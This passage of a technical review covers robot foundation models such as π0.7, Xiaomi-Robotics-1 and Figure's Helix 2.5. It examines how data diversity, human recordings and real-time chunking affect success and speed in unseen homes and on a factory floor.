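|---|---|---|
| Full | All of it | Good |
| Random removal | A random 20% taken out | Good |
| Targeted removal | The 20% with the highest task diversity taken out | Significantly worse on every task |

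The random version controls for the amount of data. Both reduced versions trained on the same amount, so quantity can't explain the difference between them. Removing a random fifth probably did little harm because almost every kind of task still appeared in the rest, whereas removing the most varied fifth eliminated whole kinds of task and some of the skills that a new task might need.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern when they added demonstrations in places they had already covered. Adding similar data helps little, while adding different data helps a lot. But this experiment varied the tasks rather than the places. A version without the most varied tasks could still have trained in just as many homes, and the tests measured success on new tasks rather than in new rooms. A team therefore can't use the experiment to decide whether to spend its next hundred hours in ten new kitchens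 or on ten new chores in a kitchen it already knows. That would require a matching test for places, such as removing the recordings from a fifth of the homes while keeping the same mix of tasks.

Even the conclusion about tasks is somewhat uncertain, because recordings with the most varied tasks probably also contain more varied objects, wording and perhaps rooms, and comparing them with a random 20% doesn't control for these differences. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to divide very large datasets in a way that isolates diversity.

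### Short tasks without any recordings

The short tasks were:

- pressing down the plunger of a French press
- scooping rice into a rice cooker
- wiping office items such as a ruler and a pair of headphones
- spinning objects such as a desk fan and a set of gears

The team had collected no robot data for any of these tasks. π0.7 performed them from an instruction alone, roughly as well as it did with subgoal images. The images probably added little because an instruction like "press the plunger" leaves little doubt about which object to use or what to do with it. They helped most when the instruction was hard to interpret or went against one of the model's habits.

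The model could not complete longer new tasks without help. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

The model also did some familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot. The team had recorded T-shirt folding mostly on a light two-armed robot, and never on UR5e arms, a much heavier industrial pair. With subgoal images, which improved the results significantly, π0.7 folded shirts on the heavier arms successfully 80% of the time. Ten expert operators who had never folded shirts on those arms tried it three times each without practice, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. Thirty trials give a 95% Wilson interval of about 63–91%, so the two rates are similar, but such a close match is partly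 luck. The test used a new robot, but not necessarily a new room.

### What counts as a new task

Ai and colleagues report success rates for the model as a whole that are often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60–80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. At the lower rates, a robot still needs someone nearby when it tries a new chore.

They also warn that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because their data covers so many scenes that a related skill may appear under another label or within another task. After a long search for air fryer data, Physical Intelligence found two recordings from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, as well as some relevant data in DROID. The company says these look quite different from what its robot did. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that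 the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the task with the sweet potato.

Ai and colleagues reply that generalising to new tasks consists of recombining familiar skills, and that the practical benefit is the same either way because the user doesn't have to collect data. This is reasonable for a user whose chore works, but it is less helpful for predicting whether the next chore will work. That may depend on whether the data contains a similar clip, which even the developers have trouble finding out. A team does know where it has recorded, so the claim that the six kitchens and bedrooms were new is firmer than the claim that the short tasks were new.

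Companies that use these models still record their own data. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets businesses upload demonstrations, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them on their own robots. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), its partners' tasks ranged from cooking to loading a dump truck, but they improved performance in much the same way each time, by collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it, and using the failures to decide what to record next. One robot maker, Almond, spent four days on this cycle to get a robot to smooth the edges of small parts. Business users probably need higher success rates than a model can reach on a task it has never trained on, and many of their machines and workplaces look nothing like a home.

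## Training on recordings of people: Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and Helix 2.5

Most of the data behind π0.5 came from people steering robots, and this kind of data grows slowly. *RDT2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, attributes this to the hardware. Robots are expensive, so a team can't run many at once, and hard to move, so most recordings come from laboratories and factories. Recordings from one type of robot are also often of little use for training another.

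A person can record the same chores with much less equipment, such as the handheld gripper that Lin and colleagues used. A body-worn camera is even simpler, because the wearer works with bare hands.

The drawback is that people and robots have different bodies and see the work from different angles. With a handheld gripper the difference is fairly small, because the human and robot images both show two fingers closing on an object. But the robot has to carry the same model of camera and gripper. The recordings also show no robot arm, so a policy can't learn from them which positions a particular robot can reach.

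Body-worn cameras leave a wider gap between the recordings and the robot. Their video shows a five-fingered hand, usually from head height, and software has to estimate movements from the images. Some skills transfer to robots better than others. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, says in its announcement *Project Go-Big* that its robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from first-person human video alone. A person and a humanoid take much the same path across a room. For tasks that depend on the fingers, such as folding a towel, developers usually add recordings of the robot's own movements, as Heng and colleagues did with their humanoid.

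### Ten thousand hours from a redesigned gripper

Liu and colleagues built about 100 handheld grippers and used them in more than 100 homes. The original UMI design was not reliable enough for this because it had 3D-printed parts and relied on software to work out its position from camera images, which is hard when the gripper moves fast or faces a blank wall. The new version has stiffer machined parts and infrared trackers. Collectors received open-ended instructions, such as putting kitchen waste into a bag for 20 minutes with as many different objects and grips as possible. They recorded over 10,000 hours, some of it in mock apartments, nursing homes and a facility with 50 workstations.

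The team then trained a VLA with 7 billion weights on these recordings and on images with text, using no robot data, and ran it on two types of robot arm. The scenes, objects and wording of the instructions were also new to the model. The tasks were simple, such as picking up a named object, wiping a table and pressing a key on a keyboard. Each task had 256 trials, far more than most studies run, for a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points.

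The model could do the tasks, but Liu and colleagues concede that "the success rate is not high". All three test scenes were in a laboratory with constant lighting, which made the results easier to reproduce. The test is good evidence that handheld recordings alone can teach a policy to control a robot, but it provides little evidence of how well the policy would work in homes.

A later test suggests that new surroundings still lowered the model's performance. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations of laying a table, the model scored 0.58 out of 1 for task progress. When the team changed the background and lighting, its score fell to 0.33. π0.5, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, fell from 0.39 to 0.17.

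Liu and colleagues also measured how the training loss, the model's error in predicting the movements, depends on the number of weights $N$ and the amount of data $D$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The fitted value of $\beta$ is 0.225, so each doubling of the data shrinks the last term by about 14%. The models trained on each recording only once, so the loss measures how well they predicted movements they had not yet trained on, though these came from the same set of homes. Unlike the power law that Lin and colleagues fitted for training places, this formula has a floor, $E$, which neither more data nor a bigger model can lower. The floor probably exists because people do the same thing in different ways, and no model can fully predict which way the next person will choose. A robot can succeed with a different movement from the one in the recording, so the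 floor on the loss does not set a minimum failure rate.

Other companies have collected far more data with portable devices. Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, trained its GEN-0 (2025) and GEN-1 (2026) models on a collection that has reached half a million hours. Xiaomi's researchers used real robots to measure how much a policy improves in an unseen room with each extra thousand hours, which totals like this don't show.

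### Captions for 100,000 hours

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. To pre-train it, the researchers collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers and first-person cameras in homes, offices, commercial premises, industrial sites and outdoor spaces.

At this scale, labelling becomes the harder job, because people usually divide each recording into tasks and write an instruction for each one. Watching 100,000 hours of recordings at normal speed would take one person about 50 years at 40 hours a week.

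Guo and colleagues automated this. Their software cuts each recording into pieces of equal length, regardless of what is happening. Qwen3.5-27B, an existing vision-language model, then describes how the grippers and objects changed between the start and end of each piece. For example, it might write that the left gripper moved to a drawer handle and that the drawer went from closed to half open. Captioning the whole collection took about two weeks.

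These captions specify the movement more precisely than an ordinary instruction would. The recordings are cut into pieces of equal length, so a piece can start and stop in the middle of a task, and "tidy the kitchen" wouldn't specify which of many possible movements comes next. A description of how the scene looks at the end of the piece is almost enough to determine the movement, and it serves the same purpose as the subgoal images in π0.7. But people don't talk to robots this way, so the model also has to learn ordinary instructions.

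### From a handheld gripper to a robot

In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions in ordinary language and to control a robot. This stage used about 10,000 hours of data. More than 7,200 hours came from Xiaomi's own mobile and two-armed robots in a variety of household environments, and supplied 85% of the training examples. The rest came from public robot datasets including DROID, image and text data, and another 1,000 hours of handheld recordings, this time with instructions in ordinary language.

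A robot can reuse what the model learned from handheld grippers only if the same numbers mean the same movement in both. Guo and colleagues therefore express each arm movement relative to the hand's current position:

$$\mathbf{a}_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,\hat{T}_{t+i}$$

$T_t$ is the hand's position and orientation at time $t$, measured from the robot's base, and $\hat{T}_{t+i}$ is where the hand should be $i$ steps later. Multiplying by the inverse of $T_t$ cancels out the base. For example, moving from 40 to 45 centimetres in front of the base gives the same result as moving from 70 to 75, which is 5 centimetres forward. This form suits handheld grippers, which have no base. The team also made the axes of every hand point the same way, so that "forward" means the same on every device. O'Neill and colleagues had not done this for Open X-Embodiment.

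Like π0.5, the model combines a vision-language model with a smaller network that produces movements by flow matching. The vision-language model also learns to predict movements, which speeds up training. It outputs several candidate action chunks, and training corrects only the one closest to what the person did. This keeps the model from averaging several good ways of doing a task. As with the tokens in π0.5, the team hides these candidates from the flow-matching network. The network performed worse when it had access to them, probably because it copied them.

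### What the extra hours bought in unseen places

Because the team had limited computing power, it used only about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours in its tests of scale. It pre-trained a model with 5 billion weights on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of that data, then measured the model's error in predicting movements in recordings it had not trained on.

The error fell as the amount of data grew. With the two smallest amounts, it fell at first and then rose as training continued, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its recordings. With the two larger amounts, it kept falling. Bigger models also predicted better, but model size made less difference than the amount of data.

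Prediction error is a poor guide to success on a real robot, as the comparison of Google's policies showed. The more useful result comes from what the team did next. They post-trained each model on the same robot data and tested it in places that were not in the training data, with no further training. The four chores were storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. All four appear in the post-training data, but the particular objects were new. These are the overall success rates:

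| Handheld recordings in pre-training | Success in unseen places |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours doubled the success rate, and the last 10,000 added six points. However, the failure rate fell steadily, by about 19% with each doubling of the data, both between 2,500 and 10,000 hours and between 10,000 and 20,000. If this continued, halving the failure rate would take about ten times as much data, and the full 100,000 hours would give a success rate of about 85%. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only three rounded figures and assumes that more data could eventually remove every failure.

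Pre-training helped most with storing shoes, raising success from 0% to 75%. Larger models also did better. With all 20,000 hours of data, success was 61% for the smallest model (2.6 billion weights), 75% for the middle one and 79% for the largest (10.5 billion).

The text of the paper doesn't give the number of trials or test places, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. For storing shoes, the three model sizes scored 58%, 75% and 92%, which fits 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 trials. If each model did have 12 trials, the 95% Wilson intervals for the smallest and largest models overlap (32–81% and 65–99%). The rise from 26% to 75% is much too large to be chance with any plausible number of trials, but the gap between 75% and 79% could easily be chance.

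Guo and colleagues varied the hours of handheld recordings, but more hours presumably also brought in more homes, objects and tasks, and any of these could have produced the gain. In the pouring and pavement experiments, extra recordings from the same places soon stopped helping, so the variety probably mattered more than the hours. But a company can't tell from Guo and colleagues' experiment whether to send its collectors to new buildings or have them stay longer in each one.

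The baseline is fairly strong. It started from a vision-language model trained on web data and went through the same post-training on robot recordings from many homes, so the improvement does come from the handheld recordings. The test doesn't compare them with spending the money on more robot data. Twenty thousand extra hours of teleoperation might have helped just as much, but would have been far more expensive.

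### Xiaomi's results on new tasks

Pre-training also helped when the team fine-tuned the model on four chores missing from Xiaomi's robot data, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer. After fine-tuning on 36 hours of recordings in total, the model succeeded in 75% of 40 trials, compared with 40% for π0.5. The Wilson intervals, 60–86% and 26–55%, don't overlap. The comparison may still favor Xiaomi's model, because its post-training data came largely from the company's own robots, while π0.5 had to adapt to those robots.

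On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, the model succeeded in 13.9% of trials, ahead of the previous best of 8.8% but far behind the expert human operators. The 100,000 hours of recordings made elsewhere therefore helped only to a limited extent.

### Paying people to film their work

Figure gets its recordings through an app, paying members of the public to film themselves doing chores or their jobs. The company launched the app quietly in May 2026 and relaunched it as Index on 25 August, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (*Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家*, 2026).

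According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the app had 264,000 downloads in 108 countries by then, and 44,000 people used it each week. Together they uploaded 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, they uploaded as much video as Xiaomi's whole collection in less than three days.

Much of that video is probably unusable. Figure's software filters out poor recordings, and staff check samples from individual users for attempts to fool the filters, which are to be expected when people are paid to upload. The company then removes near-duplicates, balances the mix of tasks and adds captions. Filming in people's homes also raises privacy problems, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge for their own, much smaller collection.

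Every 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects and 116 different environments, or about one environment for every nine hours. Liu and colleagues had more than 10,000 hours from just over 100 homes, or roughly one home for every hundred hours. Figure's numbers won't grow in proportion to the hours recorded, because tasks will recur, so 10,000 hours won't contain 3,730 different tasks. But if the number of places matters more than the number of hours, as the earlier experiments suggest, recruiting thousands of strangers is a much better way to collect data than sending out a small team.

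### Three chores in 30 rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure announced Helix 2.5, a model pre-trained only on Index. As 华尔街见闻 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its Figure 03 humanoid do three chores in them. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, gives the rules and the counts:

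| Chore | What counted as a success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12/140 (9%) | 87/140 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7/140 (5%) | 56/140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16/140 (11%) | 94/140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35/420 (8%) | 237/420 (56%) |

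Figure's announcement gives the baseline as 9%, but the counts in its own chart come to 8.3%. Nothing much depends on the difference.

There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute for each toy, three for each towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the bedding without following a fixed layout. They used the same procedure for both policies. 爱范儿 describes the evaluation as blind.

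With 420 trials, the Wilson interval for the overall success rate is 52–61%, which is unusually narrow for a test in real homes. But the true uncertainty is larger because the trials were clustered, with about 14 per home. Figure also said that the robot succeeded at least once in every home, but even with a 20% success rate in a given home, it would have about a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 trials. Success rates for each home would show how much performance varied between them.

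### What the strict scoring does to the comparison

Counting only fully cleared rooms as successes can widen the gap between two policies' scores. Suppose a room has 14 toys, and a policy has the same independent chance of putting away each one. A policy that clears the whole room 40% of the time then puts away each toy with a probability of about 94%, because $0.94^{14}$ is about 0.4. For a policy that clears the room 5% of the time, the probability is about 81%. So an eightfold difference in how often the policies clear the room could come from a fairly modest difference per toy.

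The real numbers will differ somewhat, since one early mistake can end a trial and some homes are harder than others. But the calculation shows why comparing Helix's 56% with scores from other studies can mislead. The test of π0.5 in homes measured task progress, so a robot that put away 12 of 14 toys would get most of the credit. Xiaomi's 75% is for different chores with different rules, so it doesn't show that Xiaomi's policy is better.

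The strict score matters more to the owner of the living room, because a robot that leaves the job unfinished nearly half the time still needs somebody to check on it. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, concludes that a substantial gap remains between these results and dependable housework.

### What "zero-shot" covered

Figure called the test zero-shot, and for the homes this was true. The company collected no data in any of the 30 homes, and the robot used the sofas, beds and surfaces already there. Figure bought the toys, towels and bedding separately, and an AI model and then a person checked that they did not appear in the recordings used to teach the chores.

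Figure fine-tuned the pre-trained model separately for each of the three chores, using recordings of that chore made in other places. The three resulting policies stayed the same for all 30 homes, and the company did not use results from those homes to choose between saved versions. Because each chore had its own policy, the robot never had to work out from an instruction which chore to do, so the test did not measure how well it follows instructions.

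According to 华尔街见闻, none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index. Figure uses this to argue that the model learned general skills instead of practising the test. The argument is reasonable, but 1.90% of such a large dataset is still a lot of footage. Even 1.90% of a single day's uploads at the August rate, before filtering, would be about 820 hours. Helix 2.5 may have trained on far more footage of people folding towels than any robot has ever recorded.

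### A baseline that started from nothing

The policies that reached 8% and 56% had the same architecture, the same training settings and the same recordings of the chores. The only difference was that the second had trained on Index first, so the gain must come from Index.

But the other policy started from random weights, so it had to learn to recognise a towel, a basket and a bed only from the recordings of the chores. Hardly any developer would train a policy this way. Lin and colleagues' pouring policy also barely worked without a vision network pre-trained on ordinary photographs. A policy that began with a vision-language model trained on web data would probably have done much better than 8% in Figure's test. Xiaomi's baseline began that way and reached 26%, although on different chores.

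The result therefore shows that pre-training on recordings of people is much better than no pre-training, but not that it is better than pre-training on web data or spending the same effort on robot recordings. Helix 2.5 did not start from a vision-language model either. Figure pre-trained it from random weights on Index alone, so 56% is still impressive for a single source of data.

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02, a different kind of model that started from a vision-language model and learned from recordings made in the place where the company tested it. On the same task, Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate across the 30 homes with half as much task data. Black and colleagues had similarly found that π0.5 matched a control trained on data from the test homes. Their control differed from π0.5 only in its data, however, while Helix 2.5 and Helix 02 also differ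 in how they were built and pre-trained. Index may be why Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### Predicting the next model's loss

Figure also tested whether more recordings of people would keep helping. It trained four models of the same size on nested parts of Index, with the largest part eight times the size of the smallest, then gave them all the same training on robot tasks. The loss in predicting the robot's next movements fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. The company used the results from the models trained on less data to predict the loss of the one trained on the most, before training it. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in loss over the eightfold range.

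This is a better test than fitting a line to points that are already known, as Lin and colleagues had to do. Such a forecast would help a company decide whether to buy eight times as much computing power. But it predicts loss, and Figure reports success rates only for no Index data and for the full model. The results therefore don't show whether the next doubling would raise the success rate from 56% to 60% or to 75%. Xiaomi's experiment is more useful here because it measured both prediction error and success in unseen places at several amounts of data, and they improved together.

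### Robot recordings are still part of the recipe

Both companies ran their own tests. Xiaomi says it will release its code and trained models, which would let outsiders try them in other rooms. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the rented homes. The video can't show all 420 trials in full, because that would leave 34 seconds for each, which is too short to clear a room of toys.

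After training on recordings of people, Xiaomi's model still needed thousands of hours of robot data in post-training to work in unseen homes, and Figure's still needed recordings of each chore. Physical Intelligence has evidence that robot data also affects how much a policy can learn from people. It fine-tuned models on human video together with robot recordings, then tested them on things that only the videos had shown. In one test, the robot recordings covered putting eggs into cartons, and only the videos showed how to sort the eggs by colour.

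Human video helped more when the model had pre-trained on more varied robot data. Without the videos, egg sorting stopped improving once pre-training used about 60% of the robot data, but with them it kept improving. This is probably because a model with narrow pre-training represents a human hand and a robot gripper as unrelated, so what it learns about one doesn't transfer to the other. More varied robot data seems to make the two representations more similar.

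If that is right, recordings of people and of robots are more useful together than you would expect from the total of either, and a team that stopped collecting robot data might get less out of its human data. Helix 2.5 is a partial counterexample, since Figure pre-trained it only on recordings of people and it still learned the chores afterwards. A direct comparison would train one policy on human recordings, one on robot recordings and one on a mixture, spend the same budget on each, and test all three in the same unseen homes.

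## Speed and reliability in new places

A success rate such as Helix 2.5's 56% doesn't show how long the chores took. In their review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Only some of the causes have to do with the place being new.

### Why the robots are slow

A policy that learns by imitation copies the pace of its demonstrations. Most people work more slowly when steering a robot than when using their own hands, so the recordings are slow. Speed labels can't reliably make π0.7 work faster than its fastest recordings.

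Mistakes also slow robots down. A robot that drops a shirt has to pick it up again, and unfamiliar objects probably make such mistakes more common. π0.5 is good at trying again, which raises its success rate but makes it slower.

The third cause is computing. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out part of an action chunk, stops, sends new images to the network and waits for the next chunk. If it moves for $M$ seconds and waits for $L$ seconds, it stands still for this share of the time:

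$$\frac{L}{M+L}$$

A robot that moves for 0.5 seconds and then waits 0.24 seconds stands still for about a third of the time (0.24/0.74). A job with 60 seconds of movement then takes 89 seconds.

### Tokens against flow matching

How long a robot waits for its next movements depends heavily on how the policy produces them. Pertsch and colleagues timed π0, which uses flow matching, and the version of it that outputs FAST tokens. *FASTer* (2025), a later paper on action tokens, timed both again on newer hardware.

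| Test | Graphics processor | Flow matching | FAST tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second of movement | RTX 4090 | Within 100 ms | About 750 ms |
| One simulated arm, 20 steps | RTX 5090 | 176 ms | 197–556 ms |
| Robot with 21 joints, 32 steps | RTX 5090 | About 230 ms | 1,100–3,000 ms |

Flow matching took longer on the newer processor, so the software and set-up also affect the times. So only times in the same row are comparable.

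The token version typically needs 30 to 60 passes through the large language model, one per token, while flow matching needs one pass through it and about ten through a much smaller network. If the robot moves for half a second at a time, a 100 ms wait between movements leaves it still for 17% of the time, and a 750 ms wait leaves it still for 60%. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, the token-based policy took about twice as long to clear a table.

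Models can generate tokens faster than this. *FASTer* describes one that writes several tokens in each pass and needs only 112 ms for the single arm. Flow matching can also be faster. *FlashVLA* (2026) works on several future chunks at once, each at a different stage of noise removal, so every pass through the smaller network finishes one chunk. This makes the smaller network's part of the work up to 20 times faster.

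But some delay will remain. Black, Galliker and Levine report in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) that π0 needs 46 ms on an RTX 4090 just to process its inputs, before it starts generating movements. A robot that receives 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 ms.

### Computing the next chunk during the movement

The alternative is to start computing the next chunk before the current one runs out, but the two chunks may not fit together. Suppose the current chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the next one takes it under. By the time the next chunk is ready, the arm is already moving up, and switching would make it jerk. Averaging the two chunks might send it into the obstacle.

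Real-time chunking, the method that Black, Galliker and Levine introduced, makes the new chunk continue the old one. With a 50-step chunk, 50 commands a second and a delay of 120 ms, it works like this:

1. The robot carries out 25 steps, then sends its current images to the network and keeps moving.
2. The network will need six steps' worth of time, so the next six movements of the old chunk are certain to happen. The method fixes them as the first six movements of the new chunk.
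3. The network fills in the remaining 44 so that they follow on smoothly and take account of the new images. It also gives some weight to the rest of the old chunk, less and less for movements further ahead.
4. The robot switches to the new chunk at its seventh movement.

The team tested this with π0.5 on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and putting dishes in a sink. They ran 480 trials over 28 hours of robot time, adding 100 or 200 ms of delay in some of them. Real-time chunking worked equally well at every delay, while the stop-and-wait method got steadily worse as the delay grew. With the added delays, two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much that they triggered the robot's safety stop.

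Without the added delays, real-time chunking carried out the same movement about 20% faster than stopping and waiting, roughly the gain expected from removing a 0.09-second pause after each half second of movement. Even when the researchers subtracted the pauses from the completion times, the robot finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking, because it made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries. Pausing changes how an arm moves, and the demonstrations contain no such pauses, so pausing is a form of distribution shift. With ten trials per task in each condition, the overall advantage was statistically significant only under the added delays.

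The original method needs extra computation every time it removes noise, which raised the model's own delay from 76 to 97 ms. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), Black, Ren and colleagues moved this work into training. For each example they pick a random delay of $d$ steps, show the network the first $d$ demonstrated movements without noise, and train it to produce only the rest:

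$$\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_{d+1:H} \mid \mathbf{o}, \ell, \mathbf{a}_{1:d})$$

where $H$ is the length of the chunk. On making espresso and building boxes, this version matched the original in success and speed, with a total delay of 108 ms instead of 135 ms. Both were faster than stopping and waiting.

π0.7 uses the training version, with simulated delays of 0 to 12 steps. At 50 commands a second, 12 steps are 240 ms. The model itself needs between 38 and 127 ms on a data-centre processor, according to Ai and colleagues, which leaves some room for the network connection. The real delay varies, though. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) lists the network, the scheduling of the graphics processor and the queue of commands as causes. A robot that relies on a remote computer might therefore run less smoothly over a stranger's Wi-Fi than in its developers' laboratory.

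A robot that moves smoothly can still react slowly. In the example with 25 steps per chunk, the robot acts on images that are between about 0.1 and 0.6 seconds old. That hardly matters for a plate resting on a counter, but it does for a cup sliding off the edge. If the chunks are short, long delays also cause pauses. A policy that takes 750 ms to compute one second of movement runs out of actions half a second before its next chunk is ready. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) shows that token-based policies can run without pauses if the delay is manageable, but notes that this guarantees faster movement, not success.

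### Throughput against specialists

Removing pauses can't make a robot faster than the people who taught it. To exceed their speed, Physical Intelligence has used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through practice. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes steps in to correct it. A second model learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. Movements that bring success closer than expected get a "good" label, which the policy uses much as π0.7 uses its quality labels. Because the estimate is of the steps remaining, the labels favour speed as well as reliability.

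On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) and roughly halved failures. Throughput depends more on speed than on reliability. For example, a robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time manages 18 successes an hour. Eliminating its failures would raise this to 20, while halving the time per attempt would raise it to 36.

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7, a single general model, with these specialists on four tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building boxes. π0.7 was competitive on all four and had higher throughput than the specialists on the button-up shirt and the boxes. Ai and colleagues give throughput relative to the specialist, so the comparison doesn't show how many shirts a robot folds in an hour with either model.

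All four tasks were in π0.7's training data, which included recordings of the specialists practising. The result is good evidence that one model can learn the skills of several, but it isn't evidence about speed in new places.

Published measurements of throughput in unseen homes are scarce. The closest is Amin and colleagues' report that a π\*0.6 specialist folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, but they don't give a rate. Rivière and Denain report that π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. If both reports describe the same run, the robot folded fewer than 25 items an hour, but that rate would cover only one chore in one home. Figure's test in 30 homes allowed three minutes per towel, which sets a maximum time for a successful attempt but doesn't show the robot's actual speed.

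### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain chose five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three navigation tasks. For each, they looked for the best robot of any shape, leaving out robots that follow a script or that a person steers. They used papers, company demonstrations and interviews with roboticists to judge how reliable, fast and expensive it was, and how well it worked in new places and with new objects. They placed each task in one of five categories: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment, and production deployment.

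| Household task | Rating | Speed compared with a person | Shown in new places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | About 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 for jeans | Yes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Slow, with videos often sped up as much as 10 times | Yes |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower, for parts of the job | For some parts |
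| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | About 10 times slower | Hardly |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Within 2 times | No |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | No |

The faster robots in this table are not necessarily closer to being useful. The robots that water plants are quick but spill water on the floor, while the laundry robots are slow but closer to being useful. This supports the review's conclusion that speed is not the main obstacle, since a household robot can work while its owner is out.

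The argument is weaker for paid work. The review suggests that a robot can make up for its slowness by working 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot 3 times slower than a person would do just under 7 hours of human work, and one 10 times slower would do 2. So only robots at the fast end of the range come close to matching an eight-hour shift.

Reliability is highest where the surroundings stay the same. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain say that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time. The start-up DYNA reports that its robot folded over 200,000 towels for commercial laundry clients in three months, 99% of them acceptably. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 95% of attempts with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. They averaged only about 52% on difficult tasks that included using a key.

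Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck and advise that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed." They found reasonable evidence of transfer for only two household tasks, laundry and tidying. Their review relies heavily on what companies chose to publish, and it came out before π0.7 and Helix 2.5. The newer results add evidence for those same two kinds of task, and some for following instructions in unseen kitchens, but none comes near 99% reliability.

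### Adapting π0.5 to one packing task

A factory is in some ways easier for robots than a home, because its owners can keep the lighting constant and everything in place. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) at Siemens tested how much this helps in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*. At a plant in Erlangen, Germany, two robot arms had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile, put it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box, and press it down so the lid would close.

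The team started in a laboratory, where they recorded about 900 demonstrations to find a way of doing the task that people could teleoperate consistently. A person would shake the bag to settle its contents, but they dropped this step because it was hard to teleoperate and π0.5 has no memory with which to keep track of repeated movements. They then had about two weeks at the factory, and made the task harder in rounds:

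| Round | Demonstrations | What the bags were like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | Few bags, easy to grasp, contents settled at one end |
| 2 | 199 | Some bags needed moving before the robot could grasp them |
| 3 | 1,401 | Full, jumbled piles, as in production |
| Between rounds | 242 | Recoveries from failed grasps and poor placements |

After each round, the team fine-tuned π0.5 on all the factory data collected so far, and moved on only once the policy succeeded at least 70% of the time. The final dataset had 2,535 demonstrations, totaling about 10 hours. The robots also used real-time chunking, which the team found critical for smooth and accurate movement.

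In the final test, the policy had to empty bins of 30 bags, with one minute for each bag. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the contents stayed on top of the product. In 23% the robot picked up several bags at once, in 15% it didn't push the bag fully into the box, and in 15% it grasped the bag badly or not at all. Some attempts had more than one of these faults.

Zhu and colleagues don't give a final success rate, writing only that the rates "did not meet expectations", but their breakdown of the failures allows a guess. The percentages for the two bins with jumbled bags are multiples of one thirteenth, which fits 13 failures in each bin. With 30 attempts per bin, the success rate would be 57%. Twenty-six failures per bin would also fit and would mean a 13% success rate, but this seems less likely for a policy that had passed 70% on the easier rounds.

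The study didn't test π0.5 without local data or compare it with a policy that had no pre-training, so it doesn't show how much the model's broad training helped. It does show that broad training plus ten hours of recordings from the exact workplace was not enough for one fiddly job. The room was no longer new to the policy, but it still failed because it couldn't detect the edges of transparent bags or a cable under a manual. The team traced many of the failures to cameras with a poor view. So a company shouldn't count on a robot working without local data. It should expect to record its own, as Physical Intelligence's business partners do, and to spend time on cameras and recovery from mistakes.

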